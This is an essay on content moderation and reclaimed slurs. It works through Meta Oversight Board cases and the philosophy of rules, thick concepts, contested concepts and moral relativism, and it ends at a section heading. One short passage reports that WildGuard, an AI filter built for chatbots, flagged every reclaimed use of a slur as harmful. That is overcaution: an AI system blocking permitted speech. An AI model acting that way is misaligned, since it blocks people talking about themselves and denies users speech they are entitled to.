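# Specifying and measuring values where cultures differ and judgement depends on context: the case of content moderation

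## What is being decided, and by whom

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules, and deciding whether each item stays up, comes down or reaches fewer people. Newspaper editors have always made similar choices. In *Inside content moderation*, Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn say online moderation differs because a post crosses the world in seconds, and what is harmless in one country can break the law or the social norms of another. A norm here means a group's shared standard of what is acceptable, written or unwritten, whether or not it is morally right.

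Many platform rules rely on words such as "hateful", "degrading" or "indecent". Whether such a word fits a post can depend on who is speaking, to whom, for what purpose, where and when. A contextual ethical judgement is a decision about what is acceptable that can change with those facts, even when the words or image stay the same.

### A reported post

In an invented case, a man posts a photograph of six people standing soaked at the edge of a Pride march, with the caption "Look at these Xs, out in the rain", where X stands for a slur for gay men. The man is gay, the six are his friends, and they all call each other by the word. It is a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the targeted group use among themselves with a different meaning. A stranger sees the post, takes it for abuse and reports it as hate speech, but on these facts it should stay up.

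The right decision can change with the facts behind the post, even though the person deciding sees the same photograph and the same eight-word caption. If the author is not gay and came to the march to jeer, the caption is the insult the stranger took it for, and the post should come down. If the author is gay but puts the picture in the public group of a village where one of the six friends grew up, and nobody there knew that this friend was gay, the post exposes him and may put him in danger. If one of the six fell out with the author last week and asked him to stop using the word, and the author has sent him the picture every hour since, the author is harassing him.

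Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals, and the Board can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed and then restored once the Board asked about them. In one, a Facebook user in Ecuador called a friend "my cholo", a word with a long history as an insult to Indigenous and mestizo people of lower social class. Meta restored the post because Ecuadorians often use the word with affection. In another, a user filmed themselves in Berlin speaking Turkish and used a Turkish slur for gay men. Meta restored that post because the user was describing themselves.

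A post often lacks the fact needed to judge it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities to judge posts containing slurs for their own group. Even they disagreed about how to read the posts when clear signals of identity and intent were missing.

Plenty of moderation involves none of this. An account that pastes the same link under ten thousand photographs is sending spam whoever reads it. For known images of child sexual abuse, platforms use hash matching: software turns each uploaded file into a short code and compares the code with those of images already identified. This works because, as TSPA's *Common Automation Models* puts it, "there is effectively no context" that would make such an image acceptable. (TSPA is the Trust & Safety Professional Association, which publishes a curriculum for people who do this work.)

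A single topic can include both easy and contextual cases. Meta (2022) counted adult nudity among the more straightforward areas, where a reviewer need not know the language of the post, and much of it probably is straightforward. But moderators applying a rule against nudity also have to judge classical sculpture, hyperrealistic painting and news photographs of war, where the decision depends on context.

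Other automated decisions have the same structure. A company that reviews advertisements must decide whether a picture is indecent for the people who will see it, and a chatbot must refuse abusive requests without refusing an honest question about an abusive word. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran 300 posts containing slurs through WildGuard, a filter built mainly for conversations with chatbots. It flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as a harmful request. The test was somewhat unfair because the inputs were posts, not requests, but a deployed filter that did this would block people talking about themselves.

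### Having a value, specifying it, measuring it

People arguing about such posts tend to confuse three things. The easiest is having a value. In 2022 Meta listed "Dignity" among its values and said it expected users not to harass or degrade others. The person who wrote the invented post, the stranger who reported it and the reviewer could all accept that and still disagree about what to do with the photograph.

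Specifying a value means saying in advance what counts. Meta's current public rule, *Hateful Conduct*, bars content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs", and defines slurs as words that by their nature shut out and intimidate people because of their race, sexual orientation or another characteristic on a protected list. It makes an exception for slurs that speakers use self-referentially or in an empowering way, provided the intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta "may remove" the post. The invented caption is hard to judge under this rule because its use of the slur is friendly, but nothing in its eight words makes that plain.

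Measuring means assigning one case a label, such as "violating" or "not violating", or a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the post is hateful. The number can look more exact than the judgement behind it. The specification defines what is being measured, so a precise result does not help if the specification is poor.

An example in TSPA's *Policy Development* shows how a rule can produce the wrong result even when reviewers apply it correctly. A platform wants to discourage sexualised imagery, so it prohibits photographs of female nipples. This also removes pictures of mothers breastfeeding, so the platform adds an exception for breastfeeding. The exception then allows fetish images of people breastfeeding adults or animals. The policy team narrows it to "a human child", and now has to tell reviewers how to judge a child's age and whether the child must be latched to the breast. Operationalisation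 means turning an abstract aim into tests that a person or machine can apply to a case, and most of the disputes in this field are about whether an operationalisation still reflects the value it came from.

### From the public rule to the appeal

A platform's policy usually has two layers. The public layer, often called community standards, is readable and fairly loose. The internal layer contains enforcement guidelines, with decision trees and worked examples, and supporting lists of banned organisations, slurs and the like. Companies have mostly kept this layer private, partly because people who want to evade the rules would study it. Founders or early staff write the first version of the policy. As the company grows, lawyers or a dedicated content policy team tend to take over. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* also lists product policy teams, who may tighten a general rule for one product,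 such as advertising.

The slur list may matter more for the invented post than anything in the public text. Meta keeps a separate list for each "market", a combination of country and language or dialect, and its market experts audit the lists every year. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) found that Meta had audited one Arabic term after the Board took up a case about it. Meta then dropped the term from its "Arabic" list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb. Users could not see the lists or the criteria, and the Board could not tell whether a word listed in one market was banned only there or everywhere.

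Somebody then has to turn the guidelines into labelled examples. Raters judge examples for a dataset or a test but don't decide what happens to live posts. Moderators apply the policy to live posts, and their decisions can also become training examples. Engineers use these examples to train a classifier, a model that outputs a category or a score. The classifier may well miss whatever the examples leave out. After Meta left up two posts that used emojis hatefully, the Oversight Board told the company to audit its training data and add examples with emojis.

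An automated system may score the post when the stranger's report arrives, or sooner if the platform scans posts unprompted. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns separate probabilities for hate and for harassment. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a post is removed, and Chance and Chang point out that this threshold is hidden even though the categories are visible. Newer systems give a large language model the written policy to apply directly. Either kind of system may remove the post, leave it up, or pass it to a person.

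The reviewer often works for another company. According to Meta, in early 2022 its partner firms employed over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites, covering over 50 languages. Meta wanted people from Mexico, not just any Spanish speakers, to review Mexican posts, and said local knowledge was especially useful for judging slurs. The platform's operations staff manage these vendors and check their work, but as TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* explains, the platform does not choose the vendor's reviewers or oversee their daily work. Regional specialists employed by the platform can usually see more of the background to a case, but they handle tens or hundreds of items where vendors handle thousands. Stenzel and colleagues object that companies send distressing, badly paid work to places such as Kenya and the Philippines, while people in the Global North write most of the guidelines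 and design the algorithms.

Content review is shifting quickly from people to software. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that by Meta's account AI already did half of its content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gave the target as more than 90% for certain formats by the end of the year. By November Meta employees were complaining to the Guardian that the new systems missed nuance, above all outside English, and took down posts they should have left. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, also carried the company's reply that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all violating content can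 improve while the handling of reclaimed slurs gets worse. Meta has not published the figures that would settle it. The Oversight Board asked in 2024 for accuracy results that outsiders could compare across languages, and was still waiting for them in June 2026.

A reviewer's decision depends on what the reviewer can see as well as what the reviewer knows. In 2025 a Brazilian user posted nine images on Instagram about lesbian couples of an older generation. Two contained "sapatão", a slur that the user was reclaiming. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* records that Meta removed one of the other images, which contained no slur. The Board did not establish how that happened, but in an earlier case it had found that the review system did not show moderators the full set of images.

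If the post is removed, the user who wrote it can appeal. Some appeal forms accept only the request itself, while others have a text box. In the invented example, the user could write there that the six people are his friends. TSPA's *User Appeals* notes the drawback that users could also write something false.

The Arabic case shows how a post can pass through repeated reports, reviews and appeals. In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer Arab culture posted pictures of words that people use to insult effeminate men, and explained in the caption that it aimed to reclaim them. Users reported the post within three hours, one for nudity and another for sexual solicitation. One moderator left it up, and another removed it as hate speech. The account holder appealed and a third moderator restored it. Someone then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again, and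 on a further appeal a fifth confirmed the removal. All five were fluent in Arabic. Meta could not explain the errors to the Oversight Board, because its moderators did not record their reasons.

Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice and filled in an internal form. Passing a case to someone with more time, knowledge or authority in this way is called escalation. The Board observed that people who do not post in English, or who belong to groups with few members on Meta's staff, are less likely to be this lucky.

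### Two errors and who pays for them

Content moderation can produce wrongful removals (false positives) and missed violations (false negatives). Either error can come from the specification or from the measurement. A badly written rule led to the removal of the breastfeeding photographs. Reviewers removed the Arabic post because they misapplied a rule that already had an exception for it, so redrafting the rule might not have prevented the mistake.

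A wrongful removal directly harms the post's author, sometimes financially. One user whose post Meta had removed over a reclaimed slur told the Oversight Board that the post helped them book performances. In countries that punish gay people for speaking openly, social media may be one of the few places where they can speak at all. Hostile users can also exploit the risk of wrongful removal. The holder of the Arabic account described trolls who reported its posts en masse.

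Missed violations harm the people a post attacks, and the harm can be far worse than that of a wrongful removal. Stenzel and colleagues cite the anti-Rohingya material that spread on Facebook in Myanmar in 2017 and contributed to violence and displacement. They also cite the case of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor whose murder in 2021 led to a lawsuit against Meta after hateful posts about him stayed up despite repeated reports. Harm on that scale is a strong argument for removing doubtful posts quickly, but the argument is weaker for slurs because both kinds of error often harm the same group. Gay men, for example, are the targets of abuse that moderators miss and also lose posts that moderators misread.

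TSPA holds that no balance between the two errors is correct for every platform. A system that receives only the picture and the caption cannot treat the jeering stranger's post differently from the friend's. A stricter threshold removes both posts and a laxer one leaves both online, so the system's designers can only choose which mistake it will make.

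## Why a written rule does not settle the hard cases

Suppose the reviewer of the reported photograph knew every missing fact: the author is gay, the six people are his friends, and they all use the word. The reviewer would still need a rule for turning those facts into a decision. Since at least the 1940s, philosophers of language, law and ethics have given reasons to doubt that anyone can write such a rule for every case. Some of their arguments apply to any general word, even a plain one like "vehicle", while others apply only to words that express a moral judgement.

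### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people can state rules in general words only if each word has some standard instances that nobody doubts, which he called the core of settled meaning. But nature and human invention keep producing things that share only some features of the standard instances, and these fall into a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can use logic to work out what follows if a toy car is a vehicle, but not to determine whether it is one. Someone has to decide, and a sound decision depends on some idea of what the rule ought to do.

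Hart also described the tempting mistake of treating a few features of the standard case as a definition. If a vehicle is defined as something that travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself, an electric toy car counts as a vehicle and a bicycle does not, regardless of the effect on the park. Moderation guidelines written as decision trees carry the same risk. One such tree might require moderators to check whether the caption contains a listed slur, whether the slur refers to people in the picture, and whether the author says in the post that he is gay. For the friends' photograph the answers are yes, yes and no, so the moderator removes the post.

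Friedrich Waismann had made a more general version of the point in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that, for Waismann, a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Speakers had defined "gold" to distinguish it from the alternatives they knew about, and had never needed to consider this one.

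Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that by agreeing that a tall man is at least 1.835 metres tall. They cannot remove open texture this way, because nobody can predict what the next odd case will be. "Mother" seemed clear enough while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology allowed these to be two different women, the word's usual meaning no longer settled which of them was the mother.

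Meta's exception for people who use slurs about themselves assumes a human speaker. Suppose a gay man's phone wrote a caption containing a slur for gay people, having learned from his old posts how he talks to his friends, and he shared it without reading it. It is unclear whether anyone used the slur self-referentially, and the people who drafted the exception probably never considered the question. Ordinarily, the reviewer's doubt is about whether the author is gay, which has an answer even if the reviewer doesn't know it. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate these two kinds of doubt properly. The distinction matters in moderation because more information can resolve doubt about the author, but not doubt about whether the exception covers a case like the phone's caption.

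Open texture means that any definition leaves some possible case undecided, but that case may be remote. As Shapiro and Roberts point out, people make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand. When a strange case turns up, they can decide whether the term applies, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A policy team can do much the same by adding a clause. Rules should therefore be expected to need amendments, but that is a poor reason to do without them.

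Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought Hart was wrong even about the easy cases. He said a car is an easy case because any likely purpose of a rule against vehicles in the park, whether quiet or safety, would keep it out. He contrasted this with a working Second World War truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but it threatens nobody's quiet or safety.

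His second example is a law that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Fuller suggested that a judge could free the passenger, fine the other man and still be faithful to the law. The friends' caption is like the passenger's case, since it breaks the wording of the slur rule but does nothing the rule exists to prevent, while a jeering caption that avoids every listed slur is like the case of the man with the blanket.

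People can therefore judge the photograph better by the rule's purpose than by its wording, provided they agree on the purpose. If the slur rule exists to protect the people a post describes, the photograph is harmless. If it also exists to protect anyone who might see the word, a gay man who once heard it shouted while strangers beat him has some claim to protection too.

Experiments suggest that people use both a rule's text and its purpose to judge whether someone has broken it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that text influenced these judgements more than purpose did. Moral purpose had more effect when conditions favoured a spontaneous answer, and text had more when they favoured analysis. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* describes a cross-national study that used a zero-tolerance law on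 drinking and driving. A driver who had used mouthwash containing alcohol violated only the law's text, and a driver who had taken ecstasy violated only its purpose. Text and purpose both affected participants' verdicts regardless of nationality, but participants relied more on text when encouraged to coordinate with others. Thousands of moderators who must reach the same decision also need to coordinate, so they have a reason to read rules literally even where doing so gives a worse result.

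### What happened when people tried the rule

David Turner made Hart's example into an online game, No Vehicles in the Park. Players read the one-line rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then decide whether each of a series of short scenarios breaks the rule. Dan Luu analysed Turner's data in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* and found 9,432 different sets of answers from 36,902 people. The most common set came from 11.7% of players. The next two, at 8.5% and 6.5%, differed from each other only over a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial. No other set got much more than 1%, and the median player gave exactly the same answers as 0.16% of the others. Most of the players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so a broader public would probably have disagreed more.

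These numbers look worse than they are, because matching someone on every question is a strict test. If nine players in ten gave the more common answer to each of twenty questions, independently of their other answers, only about 12% would give it to all twenty. In *No Vehicles In The Park* (2024), a MetaFilter discussion of the actual game, players reported agreeing with the majority on anything from 52% to 100% of the questions, and some of those at 100% could not see what was supposed to be difficult.

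Luu's answer to people who found the rule obvious was that a majority on each question doesn't mean most people hold any one set of views, and that people are bad at predicting what others will find obvious. That is fair, though a platform needs agreement about each post more than agreement across a whole list of posts. Even so, if one moderator in ten disagrees about a common type of post, a large platform will treat a great many identical posts differently.

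The MetaFilter discussion also suggests some reasons why players disagreed, even though they all had the same facts and no personal stake in the park. The player who scored 52% had followed the instruction to read the rule literally. Another said that no competent park would enforce the rule against emergency services, and that an aircraft is not a vehicle. A third counted the tank as a violation because some vehicle must have brought it there.

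### Words that describe and judge at once

Unlike "vehicle", which only describes, "degrading" also condemns. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts like "degrading" thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that he thought their use was both "guided by the world", because the facts help determine whether the word fits, and "action-guiding", because the word often gives someone a reason to act. "Cruel" and "courageous" are also thick, while "good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate an act but tell you almost nothing else about it.

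To operationalise "degrading", a policy team has to replace it with a description that a reviewer can check. John McDowell argued in 1981 that no such replacement works for thick concepts like this one. If a thick concept could be split into a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases and a separate attitude towards them, an outsider could learn which cases it covers from the description alone, without understanding why anyone cares about them. McDowell held that an outsider cannot do this, at least not in a way that carries over to new cases, and concluded that the concept cannot be split.

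An outsider might notice that posts people call degrading often show someone dirty, wet or undressed and often contain a slur, and turn this into a checklist. The picture of six soaked friends scores high, while the same picture with the caption "How brave of them to go out looking like that" scores lower, though it may be much nastier. The outsider can add an item for sarcasm, and then an exception for sarcasm between friends. But to know which item to add next, the outsider needs some understanding of what it means to degrade a person, which the checklist was meant to make unnecessary.

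The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which is supported mostly by thought experiments and the failure of past attempts to find a neutral description. Nobody has managed to say in neutral terms what all the ways of being cruel have in common, but that doesn't prove nobody could. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, also objects that the argument assumes too much about what its opponents must believe.

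Some of those opponents accept the second premise and reject the first. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse a courageous act as one in which somebody accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and which is good for that reason. Their analysis separates description from evaluation, but you still cannot apply it without a view about which goods are worth the risk. A policy writer does not need to settle this dispute about the nature of moral language, because McDowell and these critics agree that a reviewer cannot tell which cases count from the descriptive part alone.

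A more serious gap is that a neutral description might exist even if no one can state it, just as water was H2O before chemists found out. McDowell's defenders need the much stronger claim, known as shapelessness, that no neutral similarity unites the things a thick word covers, not even an undiscovered one.

Thick words cause a further problem when raters have to use them. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can agree that a photograph is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it. If this rater must say whether the photograph is lewd, answering "yes" endorses a morality the rater rejects, while answering "no" suggests that the photograph isn't sexual.

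### Disagreement about the word itself

W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asked why people keep arguing about what counts as art or democracy after noticing that they use the words differently. He thought many of these disputes were genuine even though no argument would end them.

His model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. The game has no points, judges or end of season. The champions are whoever plays best, and each team's supporters believe that their own team does. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest following is the "effective" champion, and everyone can accept this without agreeing that it plays best.

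Gallie required an essentially contested concept to credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and it must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept must also know that others contest their use, and must have some appreciation of the others' criteria. Democracy is one of his examples. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others equal access to political office, and others continuous participation.

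Gallie added two conditions to answer the objection that the teams are playing different games, in which case each concept should simply have its own name. First, all sides must derive their use of the concept from an exemplar whose authority they accept, as many rival political movements claim the French Revolution. Second, it must be plausible that competition between them sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved. He admitted that the second condition might fail, or that the contest might do more harm than good if it produced savage political divisions.

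Gallie was writing about words that credit an achievement, so his account fits "dignity", one of Meta's stated values, better than "hateful", which condemns. Suppose the stranger who reported the photograph is also gay and a generation older than the author. Both men look back to the movement that Pride marches commemorate. The stranger concludes from it that nobody should have to hear that word again, while the author concludes that gay people decide what to call themselves. Each understands what the other means, and a dictionary definition of "dignity" would not settle their disagreement.

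Gallie argued that the two men can give each other reasons even if no principle can settle the matter. In his example, a wavering supporter sees a rival team bring out something that the supporter already valued in the exemplar's play, and changes sides. Committed supporters of other teams don't switch, but they recognise that the performance was impressive. An argument can likewise have force for people it fails to convert. This is not moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the society that judges them, because each side maintains that its own use is better and offers reasons.

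A platform has to choose one reading of dignity for its own purposes, because the photograph either stays up or comes down. When Meta writes a reading into its policy, that reading prevails on the platform. A user who still disagrees may have understood both the word and the policy.

### Reasons that change sides

The arguments so far concern words, but moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think the problem lies in moral reasons themselves. They start from holism about reasons, which *Particularism in Ethics* defines as the view that a reason for something in one context may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Dancy gives the example that borrowing a book normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender. If you discover that the lender stole it from a library, he says, you have no reason at all to return it to the lender.

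The usual kind of moral principle is true only if some feature always counts the same way. If Dancy is right about reasons, many such principles are false, and good judgement must consist of something other than applying them. On this view, the slur in the friends' caption is part of the affection, not just a fault that the affection outweighs, and replacing it with "people" would make the caption colder. In the jeering stranger's caption, the same word is the main fault. Once one friend has asked the author to stop using it, the word counts against the author's post too.

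According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism allows that moral principles may exist but holds that rational moral thought doesn't depend on them. On this view, principles are "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not require, and using them may lead people into error.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross offered a way to keep principles. He held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not harming others. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it, and no formula ranks them. A follower of Ross could say that humiliating someone always counts against a post, and that the slur itself never mattered. On this view, the friends' caption humiliates nobody, so the verdict changes while the principle stays the same.

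The particularist can then look for cases where humiliation counts in favour, such as satire that humiliates a torturer by printing his own boasts. Ross's follower can refine the principle again, and it is hard to see how either would win outright. But a policy faces a difficulty even if Ross wins. *Reasons and Moral Principles* separates contributory principles, which state what counts for or against an act, from overall principles, which state whether the act is right. Ross defended the contributory kind and left the overall verdict, which moderators have to give, to judgement.

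Holism also leaves room for principles that include their own exceptions. For example, the principle "A slur counts against a post unless the author uses it for himself or for friends who accept it" allows the same word to count differently in different settings. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, notes that people already expect to have to refine principles, for example by adding an exception for self-defence to the rule against hurting others. Ridge and McKeever (2006), in *Principled Ethics*, defend "generalism as a regulative ideal", which is roughly the view that people should keep trying to state the principles behind their judgements even when they have no finished set. The rule about breastfeeding photographs improved in this way, although each exception brought new cases.

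Brad Hooker's more practical objection, in "Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad" (2000), is that people need to be able to predict what others will do, and that it is hard to trust somebody who gives no dependable weight to, say, having made a promise. Users deciding whether to post likewise need to predict what moderators will do, and users who appeal need a stated ground on which to contest the decision. The moderators who removed and restored the Arabic post on reclaimed words contradicted each other despite having a rule, but the rule at least gave the account holder a basis for arguing that they had misapplied it.

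This doesn't refute Dancy, because a perfect judge might still do without principles. But companies employ ordinary people who have little time for each post, and principles may help them enough to justify occasional errors. Onora O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, describes a middle position in which people use principles and judgement together. She adds that both universalists and particularists have struggled to explain how judgement works. Some particularists compare it to perception or a craft skill, which may be accurate but gives a policy team little to put in written guidance.

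### Expression and protection without a common unit

Even if the reviewer now agrees with the author about every word and every reason, the reviewer must still decide whether to leave the photograph up, which lets seven friends talk in their own way, or remove it, which spares some other gay readers a word that hurts them. A common unit for measuring both effects would help show which matters more, but nobody has found one.

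Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His example was the choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. The test is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make the legal career better. Often the higher salary doesn't make it better, so the two were not equally good. Raz concluded that the values of such options cannot be compared. A person can have good reasons for either, and must simply choose.

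Ruth Chang disputes that last step. She argues that things without a common unit can still be compared, since people can often rank things they cannot measure. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) she argued that besides being better, worse or equal, two things can be "on a par". One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was plainly more creative than a bad artist whom Chang calls Talentlessi. She imagines a chain of artists, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. No single small improvement, she argues, could turn an artist who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Since neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal, she concludes that they are on a par. A critic can reply that many small improvements could together make two artists impossible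 to compare, as grains of sand eventually make a heap. John Broome has suggested another explanation, that "better than" is vague in such cases.

On both views, a moderator needs no common unit to see that a mild joke that pleases a few friends is worth less than a person's safety. The views differ on close cases. If Raz is right, there is no true ratio between expression and protection, so a policy that scores them at 0.4 and 0.6 reflects its designers' choice. If Chang is right, the designers can still compare the two values, but a precise ratio is more exact than the comparison supports. On either view, a small change in one consideration need not decide a close case, whereas a system that removes posts scoring above 0.8 will change its decision when a score moves from 0.79 to 0.81.

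### How much a finite rule can do

No finite rule can reproduce everybody's considered judgements. If two competent people who know the same facts disagree about whether the photograph should stay up, a rule that gives one answer contradicts one of them. It is less certain whether a finite rule could reproduce all of one person's judgements. Open texture makes this very unlikely for any rule written in advance. The stronger claim, that no such rule could exist even in principle, depends on shapelessness or a strict form of particularism, and philosophers have established neither.

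Written rules are still useful. Most spam and many posts containing slurs clearly violate any sensible rule against them. A rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer can also be worth having if the alternative is thousands of moderators each following their own sense of what is degrading. How precise to make the rule is a separate choice, which a policy team can make differently for different subjects.

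The arguments also do not show that a learned system must fail. People learn to use "cruel" from examples and correction, without a definition, and a classifier also learns from examples. McDowell's outsider had only a neutral description to go on, whereas a language model has trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people praise, condemn and explain themselves. If such a model reliably predicted how gay men judge new uses of the slur, then either their judgements follow a neutral pattern, and shapelessness is false of them, or the model has learned something of their point of view.

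A trained model is still a finite procedure, though far too long for anyone to read, so it will get some cases wrong, as human moderators do. The useful comparison is between its errors and those of the people or written rules it would replace, but philosophical argument cannot establish how often each is wrong.

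## Deciding whose norms apply

Even if a system could predict people's verdicts perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whose verdicts it should predict. The author's friends would leave the photograph up, but some readers in the village might want it removed simply because it shows gay men. People who argue about platforms have proposed six sources for the norms that should apply: the company that owns the service, the law of each country, the majority in each place, the rules of each online community, international human rights law, and the judgement of the group that a post targets. All six lead to the same decision for most posts, but they led to different decisions about a video of a Dutch children's festival.

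### A family video

On 5 December 2020, a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas, the Dutch St Nicholas, and two helpers, both dressed as Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete. The helpers were white adults in black face paint, Afro wigs and colourful Renaissance-style clothes. One handed the child a hat and said the child would look like a real Pete. The Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021) records that the video had fewer than 1,000 views and that most reactions were likes, followed by loves. But one user in the Netherlands reported it as hate speech, and Facebook (now Meta) removed it the next day.

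The company had banned caricatures of Black people in blackface that August. The user appealed, saying that the video was for their child and that "the color does not matter". In April 2021 a majority of the Board upheld the removal, though no member suggested that the user had meant harm.

### What the disagreement proves

Some Dutch people see a children's party in that video and others see a racist insult. This disagreement alone does not establish moral relativism about the costume, the view that it is acceptable for one group and unacceptable for the other. James Rachels pointed out in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986) that people have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, which does not depend on what they believe.

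Rachels added that moral disagreements are often smaller than they look. Suppose one society refuses to eat cows because it believes a cow may house a dead relative's soul, and its neighbours eat beef. Both think it is wrong to eat dead relatives, but they disagree about where souls go. Much of the Dutch dispute is similarly about facts, such as whether the figure of Zwarte Piet leads children to bully Black classmates, so evidence could narrow the disagreement.

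J. L. Mackie gave a better argument from disagreement in *Ethics* (1977). He thought that differences between moral codes are easier to explain as products of different ways of life than as better and worse perceptions of one moral truth. He wrote that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round. This is some evidence against objective moral truth, though its strength depends on how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed about the facts. It doesn't support relativism in particular, since Mackie concluded that moral claims are false everywhere.

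Relativism also gives a platform less guidance than it appears to. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams described people who hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and then infer that no society should interfere with another. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because it is a rule for all societies and their premise allows only rules for a given society. A company that decided to respect every culture's norms would impose that one norm of its own everywhere.

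It would also have to decide where one culture ends and another begins. The family in the video, the user who reported it and the Black parents who object to the festival may all be Dutch. The user in Berlin who described themselves with a Turkish slur for gay men could be judged by the norms of Turkish speakers, Berliners or gay people. Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that cultures are far less unified than relativism requires. If "right" means whatever the group approves of, the first Dutch people to object to Zwarte Piet were wrong until enough others agreed with them.

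The relativist David Wong answers in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that more than one morality can be true, but that every adequate one must meet certain human needs, such as making cooperation possible. This lets a dissenter argue that the group's code fails to meet those needs, but it gives up part of the relativism.

### The company's own standard

Meta applies one set of Community Standards worldwide and tells users that the US English version is the primary text. A single standard has practical advantages. The Dutch video had viewers in Curaçao, Belgium, Germany and Turkey, and under one rule no reviewer has to decide which place's norms apply. Users can also learn one rule in advance. The Dutch video was quick to judge under Meta's rule, which treated any blackface as an attack, whatever the user intended, unless the user was condemning it or raising awareness.

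The objection is that a few executives in California can set the rule for everyone, though 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States. Meta can reply that it consults widely. It spoke to more than 60 outside experts and groups before adopting its policy on harmful stereotypes, which includes the blackface rule. A minority of the Board complained that Meta had disclosed too little about how much of this consultation took place in countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. A more serious problem is that Meta can skip consultation when it likes.

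On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited "recent elections" as a catalyst. Joel Kaplan, who ran global affairs, wrote in a post reproduced by Tech Policy Press that Meta wanted to undo "mission creep" and drop restrictions on subjects that are often debated in politics, including immigration and gender identity.

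The new text allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation. According to Meta's published change log, the list of dehumanising speech no longer includes calling women household objects or calling transgender people "it". Meta also deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. It kept its bans on blackface, Holocaust denial and slurs. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, judged that the rewrite significantly broadened what people may post.

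The exception for slurs that people use about themselves is still in place, so the friends' caption has the same status as before. But a stranger who comments under it that all six must be mentally ill because they are gay no longer breaks the hateful conduct rule.

Meta explained that people should be able to say on its services what they can say on television or in Congress. It had a point that a platform should be slow to ban opinions that many voters hold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, had supported the parts of Meta's announcement aimed at reducing mistakes, but replied that Meta was applying this standard selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The US Congress is also an odd benchmark for a rule that covers users in Ecuador and the Netherlands.

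The Oversight Board responded that April in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. It said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had published nothing about any prior human rights check. It asked Meta to assess the effects on LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and what it called Global Majority countries, and to report progress every six months. Meta must respond to such recommendations but need not follow them, so it still decides which norms to adopt.

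### The law of each country

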